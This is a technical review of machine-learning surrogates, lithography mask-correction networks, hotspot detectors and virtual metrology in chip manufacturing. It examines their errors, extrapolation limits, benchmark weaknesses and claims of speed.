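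The networks predict this factor from two partly coated holes, one exposed for twice as long as the other. Yanguas-Gil and Elam simulated 25,000 processes with different surface chemistry, all in a round hole 50 times deeper than it is wide. They recorded the film thickness at 20 depths, trained the networks on 20,000 processes and tested them on the other 5,000.

With both thickness profiles, the predicted saturation times were within 10 per cent of the simulated ones. With only one profile, the network overestimated the time by 25 per cent on average, and individual errors scattered by about 70 per cent. One profile does not contain enough information to distinguish slow film growth from fast recombination. Another network identified, with 99 per cent accuracy, which of the two dominated a process. Seven depths per profile were enough to predict the saturation time accurately.

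All of these scores come from synthetic data. The same transport model produced the training and test profiles, for one shape of hole and one reactive species. That model has matched experiments in earlier work, but the 10 per cent and the 99 per cent measure how well the networks reproduce the model. A thickness profile from a real microscope image would also contain measurement error. Finding out how well the method works in a fab would require coating real holes for the predicted time and cutting them open to check the coating.

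### Errors inside and outside the training range

Pamarty, Neuweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven surrogate model for etch rate profiles using sensor data*, trained and tested their model on real wafers. They etched 17 training wafers on one machine, varying two gas flows by up to 10 per cent either way and reducing the power by up to 10 per cent. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, learned to summarise each wafer's map of etch rates. A second step predicted those numbers from the machine's sensor readings.

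Four of the five test wafers used settings within the training range. The fifth had one gas flow 12 per cent above normal, beyond the 10 per cent limit, and its predicted mean etch rate had the largest error. The errors were smallest for two wafers well inside the range. All five predictions were within 5 per cent of the measured mean, which is a good result for 17 wafers. However, a single wafer just outside the range is little evidence of how fast the error grows further out.

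A model can also end up outside its training range when something that is not among its inputs changes, as with the replaced chamber part. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026) reviews models that infer a device's structure from its electrical curve. One model was trained on simulated diodes with varying layer thicknesses but fixed doping (the concentration of added impurities). When Wong's group tested it on simulated diodes with different doping, it predicted negative thicknesses.

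A model of gallium oxide diodes failed similarly on measured curves. It was very accurate on simulated curves it had not seen, but from the measured ones it predicted layers metres thick and more impurity atoms than there are atoms in the crystal. The measured curves contained noise and effects missing from the simulation, such as a small current at zero voltage.

Several changes to the training helped. Reducing each curve to four principal components, the main patterns of variation, brought every prediction into the physically expected range. Adding strong noise to the simulated curves put the predicted temperatures in the right range, but the individual values were still wrong. An autoencoder did better. In another project, a model trained only on simulated circuits accurately predicted resistances in a real breadboard circuit. Models trained on simulations can therefore work on real devices,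 but testing them on more simulations of the same kind is not enough to tell whether they do. An easy first check is to test them on a simulated change that the training data left out, as Wong's group did with doping.

Kulkarni measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell as the voltage across a diode rose past the training range. The median error in the predicted current was 1.9 per cent inside the range, 25 per cent between the end of the range and the built-in potential (the voltage that cancels the diode's internal barrier), and 74 per cent above that. Above the built-in potential, the diode's resistance limits the current, so the true curve flattens while the network's prediction keeps rising exponentially.

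### What physics-informed training improves

Kulkarni's network had been trained to respect the physics of the diode. Ordinary training penalises only the difference between prediction and data. Physics-informed training adds a penalty for breaking the equations that the simulator solves:

L = L_data + L_boundary + L_physics

The last term inserts the network's output into each equation and squares the difference between the two sides. The middle term does the same for the conditions at the edges of the device. Engineers can apply the physics penalty at any point in the device, even where there is no data.

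Kulkarni trained the same networks without the penalty to measure its effect. The median errors in the electric potential and the current changed little, but the error in the peak electric field, which depends on how steeply the potential changes, was about eight times larger. Large errors were also more common, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile error to the median was about twice as high for the potential and the current. Because an optimiser's search tends to pick out large errors, reducing their number may help optimisation more than lowering the median error.

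The penalty did not solve the extrapolation problem, as the errors of 25 and 74 per cent are from the physics-informed version. The penalty constrains the solution at each training voltage, but the network learns from data alone how the solution should change with voltage.

Even where the network predicted the potentials accurately, the current calculated from their slopes was off by about a factor of ten in long, heavily doped diodes. A formula based on integrals, which smooth out small errors, was far more accurate.

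*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) describes physics-informed networks as orders of magnitude slower than standard numerical methods at solving equations from scratch. A surrogate is trained only once, so it avoids this delay for each new recipe. But the physics penalty used in training enforces the simulator's own equations, so it cannot correct for physics that the simulator leaves out.

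### Why a search finds the surrogate's errors

A surrogate can mislead an optimiser even inside its validated range. Suppose that 10,000 recipes are equally good, and that the surrogate scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 nanometre. A test on randomly chosen recipes would correctly show a typical error of 1 nanometre. But the optimiser picks the recipe with the best score, and because the recipes are equally good, that is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, this recipe is overrated by about 3.9 nanometres, compared with about 2.5 if there were 100 recipes.

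For n recipes and a standard deviation of σ, the expected overrating is always below σ√(2 ln n). When σ is 1 nanometre, this limit is 4.3 nanometres for 10,000 recipes and 3.0 for 100. The overrating grows slowly with the number of recipes but in direct proportion to σ, which makes uneven accuracy dangerous. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 nanometres for 100 of the 10,000 recipes, perhaps because they lie near the edge of the box. The best-looking of those 100 is overrated by about 7.5 nanometres on average, so the search will almost always choose it over the other 9,900, even though it comes from the 1 per cent of recipes that the surrogate predicts least accurately.

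The effect can be smaller with real surrogates than in this example. Similar recipes tend to have similar errors, so 10,000 recipes contain far fewer than 10,000 independent errors. Some recipes are also truly better than others, and large enough differences outweigh the errors.

Yeh measured the effect in power modules, which switch large currents in electric vehicles. Soldering and moulding bend these modules and stress their ceramic layer. Yeh simulated the manufacturing sequence for 60 designs with different layer thicknesses and ceramics. Each simulation took about 2.9 hours. The surrogates were support vector regressions, which are simpler learned models than neural networks. Yeh ran search algorithms on the surrogates to look for designs with little bending, low ceramic stress and little permanent strain in the solder.

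When Yeh simulated the selected designs, the surrogate's predictions of bending were off by 0.5 per cent on average. But the algorithms had chosen some designs at the limits of the search range, where the surrogate underestimated ceramic stress by up to 26 per cent. Yeh added the new simulations to the training data and repeated the search twice, which cut this error to between 1 and 10 per cent. Even so, none of the selected designs had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. The stress results are only indicative, because a finer simulation grid changed the calculated stress by up to 16 per cent in either direction.

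Averaging several networks does not reliably prevent systematic prediction errors. In *EngiBench* (2025), a collection of engineering design problems, ensembles of carefully tuned networks proposed designs for an electronic circuit. In all ten runs, the circuit simulator's results differed systematically from the predictions. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) also traces poor designs to poor surrogate predictions. The search in that study became more robust when it was not guided by the best-scoring design so far, whose score might be wrong.

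Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call the effect the "optimization illusion". They define it as a case where a surrogate that was accurate on held-out data predicts that a design meets its target almost exactly, but a full simulation shows a large miss. Their work covers the design of inductors and transformers for radio chips, not fabrication.

Song and colleagues do not measure the size of the illusion. Their closest figures come from three networks that propose a shape for a desired electrical response. When the team simulated the proposed shapes, the error was 12.9 per cent for an ordinary network, 4.1 per cent for a network that predicts a probability distribution over possible shapes, and 2.7 per cent for a more stable version of that network. But these figures also reflect a separate problem. Several shapes can give the same response, and an ordinary network tends to predict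 their average, which may not work. The figures therefore do not support the paper's claim to have eliminated the illusion.

BOLD-C, the laser setting that cracked die corners, may be an example from a real machine. When the surrogate imitates a simulator, the most direct protection is to run the simulator on the winning recipe, as Yeh did. Limiting the search to well-sampled regions also helps, but may miss a better recipe near the edge.

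### From surrogate to simulator to machine

Checking a recipe in the simulator leaves open whether the simulator matches the machine. The total error of a surrogate is at most the sum of two gaps:

|surrogate − machine| ≤ |surrogate − simulator| + |simulator − machine|

Held-out simulations measure only the first gap, and the second requires physical measurements. Yeh gives figures for both, using published measurements of how far a real module bends at three stages of manufacture.

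| Stage | Measured bending (micrometres) | Simulated bending (micrometres) | Simulator error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After soldering to the baseplate | −376.4 | −307.9 | 18.2 |
| After attaching the housing | −194.8 | −129.4 | 33.6 |
| After moulding | +339.0 | +287.0 | 15.3 |

After moulding, the simulator's prediction differed from the measured value by 15.3 per cent, while the surrogate's differed from the simulator's by only 0.5 per cent. More training runs would therefore have made almost no difference to the total error. A simulator with a consistent error may still rank designs correctly, but that is not enough to judge whether a design meets a limit. If the customer allowed 320 micrometres of bending, the simulated module would pass and the real one would fail.

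The second gap can be hard to close. Yeh adjusted two uncertain quantities in an earlier version of the simulator to fit the first two stages. The error at the third stage, which the fit did not use, rose from 17.5 to 25.0 per cent, so Yeh discarded the adjustment. Changing the assumed shape of the housing from a solid block to a ring had a far larger effect. In a version that ignored slow deformation of the solder, this correction reduced the error at the housing stage from 94.5 to 4.1 per cent.

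The oxygen-plasma, deposition and diode studies measured only the first gap. Pamarty and colleagues avoided the second by training on real wafers, which limited them to 17 examples. Surrogates for lithography and laser heating also have both gaps.

### Checking claims of speed

Studies often compare the time for one network prediction with the time for one simulation, and leave out the cost of the training data. Wong criticises claims of this kind, in which days of simulation shrink to less than a second. The number of predictions needed to repay the initial cost is

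N* = (time for training simulations + time for training) / (time per simulation − time per prediction)

Boniakou and colleagues describe their search for an oxygen plasma recipe as orders of magnitude faster than direct simulation, but the surrogate's training runs took about 2,000 hours of computing. For this single search, the surrogate saves computing only if a direct search would have needed more than about 2,000 simulations. The best recipe had all four settings at the limits of their allowed ranges, and only 16 combinations fit that description. With hindsight, simulating those 16 would have found it in about 16 hours. However, engineers can run the training simulations in parallel and reuse the surrogate when prices or targets change.

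Yeh's figures are more favourable. The 60 simulations took 174 hours of computing, or 2.9 hours each, and each search for the best trade-offs then used 20,000 surrogate predictions. Running that many simulations would take more than six years, but nobody would search a simulator that way. Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the simulator would be a fairer comparison, and it might need only dozens of runs.

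Comparing a learned solver with a slow standard method also exaggerates its benefit. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that reported a learned solver for fluid equations beating a standard numerical method. They checked whether the methods were compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. The first check matters because any simulator runs faster on a coarser grid, so a solver could appear orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a finer grid.

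In McGreivy and Hakim's review, 60 of the 76 papers (79 per cent) broke at least one rule for fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and in seven the standard method beat the learned one. They had mostly chosen highly cited papers on simple geometries, so that proportion may not hold across the field. Fourteen of the 76 papers made a fair comparison, and these tended to report smaller gains. The review covers fluid equations, so it does not show how often the same faults occur in studies of plasma or lithography.

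Three papers from October 2026 support the criticism. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) accepts the finding on weak comparisons and adds incomplete cost accounting as another source of exaggerated claims. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compares many neural solvers with an ordinary simulation on a coarse 64-by-64 grid. After 80 steps, the coarse simulation's error score was 0.010 and the best neural solver's was 0.316.

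*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-tests one published neural solver on a single computer. On every non-trivial problem, the solver's errors were 2 to 40 times higher than the original paper had reported. With all computing time included, it never became faster than the standard method. Even if only the network's own calculation is counted for each new problem, the solver would need about 16 million uses to save as much time as its training took.

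## Learned models in the design of lithography masks

Computational lithography calculates the shapes to put on a mask, and it is the largest computing job in chip manufacturing. A typical set of masks for one chip can take 30 million hours or more of ordinary processor time, according to NVIDIA (2024), which sells graphics processors for this work. The best-documented learned models in this field propose a starting mask, which a physics-based program then corrects and checks. Unlike the surrogates in the previous section, these models do not replace the simulator.

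### Why a mask does not look like the pattern it prints

The features on a modern chip are often smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the light spreads out as it passes through the mask. The finest details send it off at the steepest angles, but the lens collects only the light within a certain cone, so those details never reach the wafer. One exposure cannot print repeated lines closer together than λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the width of the cone. *LithoSim* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres from one line to the next.

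Patterns above this limit still blur. Corners become round, line ends pull back, and a line with close neighbours prints at a different width from the same line on its own. According to *MaskOpt* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), shapes about a micrometre away can affect how a feature prints in the 45-nanometre generation of chips. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask. The usual changes include hammerhead shapes at line ends, small squares added to outer corners and notches cut into inner ones (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *MorphOPC*).

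To find the right distortions, a program has to predict what a mask will print. The standard approximation for the light intensity at each point of the resist is

I(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ |M ⊗ hₖ|²

Here M is the mask, and each hₖ describes one way the light source and lens blur it. The weights wₖ set how much each hₖ contributes, and ⊗ means convolution, the mathematical form of blurring. In the simplest resist model, the pattern prints wherever I exceeds a fixed threshold.

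Optical proximity correction uses this prediction in a loop. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre imec, describes a current version. The program cuts the outline of every shape into short segments, simulates the print, and measures the edge placement error, the distance between each printed edge and its target. If an edge prints 4 nanometres short, and moving the mask edge by 1 nanometre moves the printed edge by 2, the program proposes moving the mask edge by 2 nanometres. It accepts the move only if the new shape obeys the mask rules, such as minimum widths and gaps. Neighbouring segments have moved too, so the edge will probably still be slightly off, and the loop repeats.

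Inverse lithography treats the whole mask as an image and adjusts every pixel to minimise a score such as

‖Z − Zₜ‖² + L_pvb + L_epe

The first term is the mismatch between the simulated print Z and the target Zₜ. L_epe penalises edge placement errors. L_pvb penalises the process variation band, the area over which the printed edge moves when dose or focus changes. The resulting masks often have curved shapes and work over a wider range of conditions, but typically take about ten times as much computation. The score also has many local minima, where every small change makes the mask worse even though a much better mask exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the starting mask.

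### A network proposes and a solver corrects

The correction loop can start from the target pattern, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a network to supply a better starting point. Its inputs are the target, the light intensity that the uncorrected target would produce, and the sensitivity of that intensity to changes in the mask. It learned to reproduce the masks that ordinary correction reached after 16 rounds. Software converts the network's output into movements of the original segments, so the proposed mask has no curves or slivers that the mask rules forbid.

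With these starting masks, the loop needed half as many rounds. Final masks containing 192 million shapes met all seven mask rules in the test, and their simulated edge errors matched those of masks made without the network.

This order of work limits the damage from a bad proposal. If the network adds a hammerhead to the wrong line, the next simulation shows an edge out of place and the solver moves it back, usually within a few extra iterations. A very bad starting mask can leave the solver in a poor local minimum, or with errors uncorrected when it reaches its iteration limit. Either problem shows up in the final error score, and an engineer can then restart from the target pattern.

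A network that produces the final mask directly has no solver after it that could correct its errors before the mask is made. Hu, Qin and colleagues compared five such networks on ICCAD13, a set of ten test cases from a 2013 design-software contest. After training on one public data set, the networks left an average of 1.4 to 3.1 edge violations per case (points where the printed edge was outside the tolerance). On ten larger designs, they left 8.5 to 12.7. The network with the fewest violations on ICCAD13 also had the worst overall match to the target, with an error 43 per cent higher than MorphOPC's.

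### Drawing several masks and keeping the best

*Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Yang and Ren, 2026) uses a network to make local minima less of a problem. For each design, the network generates several different starting masks. A solver refines them all, and the software keeps the best result.

Yang and Ren first trained the network to imitate existing masks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In the second stage, the network generated 16 masks for each design, and a short, coarse run of inverse lithography refined each one. The reward depended on the edge errors that remained after refinement, because a good starting mask does not always lead to the best final one.

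The tests included the ten ICCAD13 cases, which were not in the training data. The baseline was CurvyILT, a leading solver that does not use a neural network.

| Method | Solver rounds | Edge errors above 3 nm, per case | Process variation band (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurvyILT alone | 300 | 32.8 | 38,612 |
| Network before reinforcement learning | 150 | 27.3 | 40,524 |
| Network after reinforcement learning | 150 | 25.2 | 40,416 |

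The network reduced the number of errors by 23 per cent with half as many rounds. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which removed a further 21 errors across the ten cases. Two cases account for all 21, and small gains and losses in the other eight cancel out. Ten cases are too few to show how much this training stage would help on other designs.

The final masks also had a process variation band about 5 per cent larger than CurvyILT's, so they are slightly less tolerant of changes in dose and focus. At the looser tolerance of 15 nanometres, the two methods were nearly equal, with 1.6 and 1.8 errors per case. The time saved is uncertain because Yang and Ren give a threefold speedup in their abstract but roughly half the run time in their results section. Refining several masks at once also takes more computing per round than refining one.

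### When the checker is wrong

The solver's corrections to a proposal are only as accurate as its model's predictions of the print. Suppose the resist model places every edge 3 nanometres further out than the real resist does. The solver adjusts the mask until the simulated error is zero, and every real edge then prints 3 nanometres short. A final check with the same model would still pass the mask. A better network or more rounds would not help, because the error comes from the mismatch between the simulator and the machine, as it did with Yeh's power modules.

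Fast models leave out a good deal of physics. *LithoSAGE* (Jin, Xu and You, 2026) describes a typical compact resist model with separate steps for exposure, the sideways spread of acid, chemical amplification and development. The model is two-dimensional, so it does not calculate how the resist varies through its thickness. A line could have the right outline and still be too thin at the top to survive the etch.

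The mask's thickness also affects how it scatters light. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say the assumptions behind compact mask models are gradually failing in chip generations below 2 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the densest layers of the newest chips, adds random variation because few photons reach each feature. Two identical shapes can therefore print differently, and a model that predicts a single outline cannot show how often a printed shape will break.

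A correct model can also miss errors if the solver uses it under too few conditions. In the imec study, the solver corrected the comparison masks only at best focus, because correcting for several focus settings on ordinary processors would have required too much computation. On real wafers, these masks printed well at best focus, but isolated lines pinched when the focus was off by 45 nanometres in one direction, and neighbouring lines merged when it was off in the other. The solver corrected the masks produced on graphics processors at three focus settings, and those masks avoided these faults.

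Yang and Ren use a simplified optical model with a fixed resist threshold, which they describe as a proof of concept. The same model supplies the reward during training, guides the solver and scores the final masks, so the study has no other way to detect a mask that scores well because of an error in the model.

*VPEvolve* (2026) applies the same approach to the instructions for mask correction, using software to propose edits. A separate program rejects edits outside a permitted list, and commercial lithography software with a fixed process model scores the rest. These checks block invalid edits but not edits that score well because of an error in the process model.

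Replacing the checker with a network would weaken the protection further. LithoSAGE predicts both the light intensity and the resist pattern, and its resist predictions are trained to match the compact model, including its omissions. It could safely rank proposals before a full simulation, but as the final check it would add its own errors to the compact model's. A low average error would not rule out a single merged pair of lines, which can ruin a chip.

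The imec team then tested its masks on wafers, taking 7,350 electron-microscope images and about 1.5 million line-width measurements. The masks computed on graphics processors kept patterns acceptable over a focus range of 80 nanometres, compared with 59 for the other masks, and the average line-width error fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. These gains come from correcting the masks at several focus settings. The study compares masks with and without the network's proposals only in simulation.

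### What the public benchmarks contain

Most academic results are based on a few public data sets. The most widely used large one is *LithoBench* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In the table, a tile is a small square cut from a layout, and vias are the vertical connections between metal layers.

| Data set | Contents | Chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| ICCAD13 | 10 metal tiles from industrial layouts | 32 nm |
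| LithoBench | 16,472 synthetic metal tiles and 116,415 via tiles | 32 nm (metal), 45 nm (vias) |
| MaskOpt | 104,714 metal tiles and 121,952 via tiles from five circuit designs | 45 nm |
| LithoSim | Over 4 million simulated prints, with 620 light sources, 13 doses and 5 focus settings | 14–28 nm (metal), 14–40 nm (vias) |

These datasets are far from current production. LithoSim simulates 193-nanometre light, and the others represent chip generations from before EUV entered production. They are also small. LithoBench's metal tiles cover about 0.07 square millimetres in total, roughly 1/300 of the area that the imec team corrected.

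MaskOpt uses more realistic circuits than LithoBench's synthetic metal tiles, but the circuits come from an open library of standard components, and an academic solver produced the reference masks. MaskOpt's networks take at most 128 nanometres of the surrounding layout as input, although shapes about a micrometre away can affect the result.

LithoSim adds a test in which a learned simulator trained on corrected masks has to predict prints from uncorrected ones, and vice versa. This is useful because a simulator inside a correction loop faces the same change, as the mask starts uncorrected and moves further from the target pattern with every round.

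Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that earlier networks may work on small clips but do not generalise to full chips. Their study is much closer to production, with 1.6 billion shapes in 25 layouts for imec's 3-nanometre process. But the layouts and the network are not public benchmarks, so other groups cannot use them to repeat the comparison.

### Graphics processors and the extra factor of two

NVIDIA's cuLitho software speeds up mask correction mainly by running it on graphics processors. In March 2024, NVIDIA announced that TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, and the design-software company Synopsys were putting cuLitho into production. In earlier tests on shared workflows, it sped up correction 45-fold for curved masks and nearly 60-fold for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges. NVIDIA claimed that generative AI doubles the speed again. The AI proposes a nearly finished mask,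 and traditional physics-based methods then produce the final one.

In the imec study, graphics processors made correction 34 times faster on average, and the network made it another 1.7 times faster, for a total speedup of 57 times. On a job that takes 57 hours on ordinary processors, the graphics processors would save more than 55 hours and the network about 40 more minutes. With correction at three focus settings, the speedup was 14-fold without the network and 24-fold with it. None of these figures includes the time to train the network.

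A learned simulator alone could not have achieved this. Calculating the image often takes only about half the run time on ordinary processors, so even a surrogate that did this step instantly would at most double the overall speed. Much of the remaining time goes to geometric operations, such as combining shapes and checking the gaps between them.

The latest figures from TSMC's use of the software are much smaller. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 1 June that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20 to 50 per cent improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors. NVIDIA (2026) does not explain the difference from the 2024 figures. One likely reason is that the earlier figures measure computing speed, while cost and cycle time also depend on hardware prices and on steps that cuLitho does not speed up. An NVIDIA product page shows a similar gap, where inverse lithography runs 40 times faster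 but produces only three to five times as many masks a day.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2024 that the company was moving cuLitho into production. Neither that statement nor the 2026 announcement says that TSMC uses masks proposed by a neural network. The announcement's text on lithography describes cuLitho only as a library for graphics processors.

### Hotspot detectors

Some layout patterns, called hotspots, are likely to print badly even after correction, so engineers try to remove them before making the mask. Simulation can find hotspots, but conventional simulators need more than 1,000 processor-hours per square millimetre, according to He and colleagues. A hotspot detector is a learned model that classifies small clips of the layout in much less time.

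A false alarm leads to one unnecessary simulation, but a missed hotspot can reach the mask, which then prints the fault on every wafer until someone replaces the mask. If two lines merge, the electrical test will probably detect the fault, but a line that is only pinched may pass the test and become a latent defect.

For years, hotspot detection appeared to be almost solved. On the standard benchmark, from a 2012 contest, detectors found about 98 per cent of hotspots and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of harmless patterns. Reddy, Madkour and Makris showed in *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection* (2019) that the benchmark was easy, because the test hotspots closely resembled those in the training data and the harmless patterns looked clearly different. A simple classifier using only pattern density also scored 98 per cent. Wuu, Pikus and Marek-Sadowska had earlier warned in *Metrics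 for Characterizing Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection Methods* that randomly splitting one set of samples into training and test data may not show whether a detector can find unfamiliar hotspots.

Reddy and colleagues built a harder benchmark and retrained two published neural detectors on it. One of its two tests included 164 hotspots unlike any in the training data. The other consisted of hotspots and harmless patterns that closely resembled known hotspots.

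| Result | Detector from 2017 | Detector from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots found, 2012 benchmark | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Hotspots found, all 1,001 in the first new test | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| Hotspots found, the 164 unfamiliar ones | 14.0% | 1.2% |
| Hotspots found, look-alike test | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Harmless patterns flagged, look-alike test | 97.8% | 97.5% |

One detector found only 23 of the 164 unfamiliar hotspots, and the other found only 2. In the look-alike test, both found nearly every hotspot because they flagged nearly everything. These detectors are old and newer ones may do better, but any detector has little basis for judging a pattern far from its training data, which is the same extrapolation problem that surrogates have.

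To make the training data more varied, Reddy and colleagues generated variants of known hotspots, labelled them by simulation and trained a detector on the larger set. False alarms in the look-alike test fell to 21 per cent, but the share of hotspots the detector missed rose from less than 1 per cent to 11 per cent. This is a poor trade-off when a miss costs far more than a false alarm. To help detect unfamiliar hotspots, the team suggests generating random layouts that obey the design rules, simulating them and adding any new hotspots to the training data.

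The harder benchmark remains in use. *Enhancing Layout Hotspot Detection Efficiency with YOLOv8 and PCA-Guided Augmentation* (2024) arranges clips from it at random into larger images to test whether a detector can find several hotspots at once. This makes the search harder, but the clips are not surrounded by the patterns they would have around them in a real circuit.

A missed hotspot is more dangerous when the detector decides which clips are simulated than when it only decides their order. In the first new test, the 2017 detector flagged about 970 of 15,622 clips. Simulating only those would save about 94 per cent of the work but miss 322 of the 1,001 hotspots. If engineers instead simulate the flagged clips first and then the rest, they see most of the hotspots early and still check the clips containing the other 322.

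A fab that cannot simulate every clip could also simulate those that look unlike the training data, whatever the detector predicts. Simulating a random sample of unflagged clips would help to estimate how many hotspots remain, but rare faults require a large sample. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one unflagged clip in 10,000 is a hotspot, engineers would have to simulate about 30,000 unflagged clips and find no hotspots.

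## Virtual metrology and run-to-run control

A fab measures only some of its wafers. Virtual metrology predicts the measurements for the rest, and errors in those predictions matter most when a run-to-run controller uses them to set the next recipe.

### Why fabs measure only some wafers

Many controllers adjust the recipe once per lot and need only one measured wafer from each lot. The patent *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (Cheng, Kao and Wu, 2014) explains that critical steps on smaller devices need a correction after every wafer. Measuring all 25 wafers in a lot would require many more metrology tools and slow production. The results would also arrive after the machine had processed more wafers with the old recipe.

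Cheng, Chen and Su (2009), in *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, point out that measuring a sample of wafers is safe only if machines do not go wrong suddenly between measurements. If a valve sticks just after the measured wafer, the machine can process the next 24 before anyone measures another. A virtual metrology model can estimate a value for each of them within seconds of receiving the machine's data. Wan and McLoone (2017), in *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, write that this keeps the benefits of run-to-run control without the cost and delay of real measurements.

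### From sensor traces to a predicted depth

Sensors record pressure, temperature, gas flow and other quantities throughout a process step, and in plasma steps a spectrometer also records the light from the plasma. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, a November 2026 study by two Korean universities and Samsung, reduces each trace to summary numbers called features. These include the mean, the maximum, the rise time, the steepest slope and the dominant frequency. The software keeps the features that correlate most strongly with the measured result on the training wafers, and fits a linear model:

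ŷ = c + Σⱼ βⱼ zⱼ

Here ŷ is the predicted measurement, zⱼ are the features, and the training wafers determine the constant c and the weights βⱼ. Suppose c is 100 nanometres and two features have weights of 2 and −1. A wafer with feature values of 1.5 and −1 has a predicted etch depth of 100 + 3 + 1 = 104 nanometres.

A model can also use the whole trace. In *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (November 2026), Li, Hsieh and Cheng put each wafer in one row of a table, with a column for every sensor at every second. Their etch data cover 53 sensors over 441 seconds, which makes 23,373 columns. They gave these tables to TabPFN-3.5, a general model trained on artificial tables. An engineer supplies reference wafers with known measurements, and the model predicts a new wafer's measurement by comparing the wafer with them. New measurements go into the reference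 set, and the model's weights don't change.

### Accuracy depends on how the test wafers are chosen

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ and Non-contact Etch Depth Prediction in Plasma Etching via Machine Learning*, etched 84 small pieces of oxide-coated wafer, each with different settings. They trained a neural network on 77 pieces and tested it on the other seven. They report a mean squared error of 7.33 for the network and 33.94 for a linear model, although the seven predictions they list give about 3.0 and 28.0. The network's error is lower in both cases, but two pieces account for more than four fifths of the linear model's error.

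In a second test, the team treated the nine measurement points on each piece as separate samples, using 604 for training and 152 for validation. Because 604 is not a multiple of nine, at least one piece must have had points in both sets. Points on the same piece usually differ by only a few nanometres, so a network trained on some of them can predict the others well.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all wafers from a lot together. They compared TabPFN-3.5 with eight other models on 3,622 wafers from six production conditions. The table shows the average absolute error, and the last column shows TabPFN-3.5's error divided by the standard deviation of the measured values.

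| Process | Wafers | TabPFN-3.5 error | Best other model's error | TabPFN-3.5 error / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion A | 495 | 0.402 | 0.572 | 37% |
| Diffusion B | 274 | 0.372 | 0.463 | 35% |
| Diffusion C | 696 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 54% |
| Diffusion D | 241 | 0.172 | 0.185 | 69% |
| Etch | 1,226 | 13.36 | 13.39 | 64% |
| Thin film | 690 | 19.73 | 20.43 | 68% |

TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest error in every condition, but on the etch data it practically tied with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. For comparison with the last column, predicting the average for every wafer would give an error of about 80 per cent of the standard deviation if the measured values are normally distributed. TabPFN-3.5's error in the last three rows is only 14 to 20 per cent lower than that.

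Li and colleagues consider speed the main drawback of TabPFN-3.5, which takes 0.8 to 5.4 seconds per wafer, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the other models. This hardly matters for control between wafers, because the etch takes about seven minutes. The choice of reference wafers matters more. With 30 reference wafers for diffusion B, the error ranged from 0.43 to 0.79 depending on which 30 the team drew. With all 222 available wafers, it was 0.32.

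The team did not test the lots in production order, so the reference set may include wafers made after the test wafers. The reported errors may therefore underestimate the errors in future production. Li and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an etching line began making a new product with the same recipe, and the existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34.

Results from a new production run can be hard to predict even when the product stays the same. In *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026) predicted the gain, or current amplification, of a light-sensing transistor from process values such as implant dose and oxide thickness. The transistor was made at a research institute in Trento, Italy. Their main data set has 260 wafers from 13 runs, and a second version adds a fourteenth run with one missing measurement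 filled in.

About half of the variation in gain was between runs, although with so few runs the 95 per cent interval extends from 3 to 74 per cent. A Gaussian process had an R² of 0.50 when trained on other wafers from the same runs. When the team held out one whole run at a time, the average R² was −1.79. The squared error was therefore on average 2.79 times that from predicting the run's own mean, though nobody knows that mean before the run. For predicting a new run, the effective sample size is closer to the 13 runs than to the 260 wafers.

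The Samsung data come from two etching data sets in production order, with line width as the target. The first 25 per cent of wafers were used for training, the next 15 per cent for tuning and a first test, and the last 60 per cent for a blind test. The new method, GRAPE, keeps its linear model fixed but adds two corrections that it updates after every wafer. One adjusts the weights of certain features, and the other adds a running average of recent errors, calculated separately for each machine and chamber.

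| R² in the blind test | 899-wafer data set | 5,798-wafer data set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Fixed transformer network | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Linear model updated after every wafer | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| AdaOTP, an earlier adaptive method | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GRAPE | 0.96 | 0.21 |

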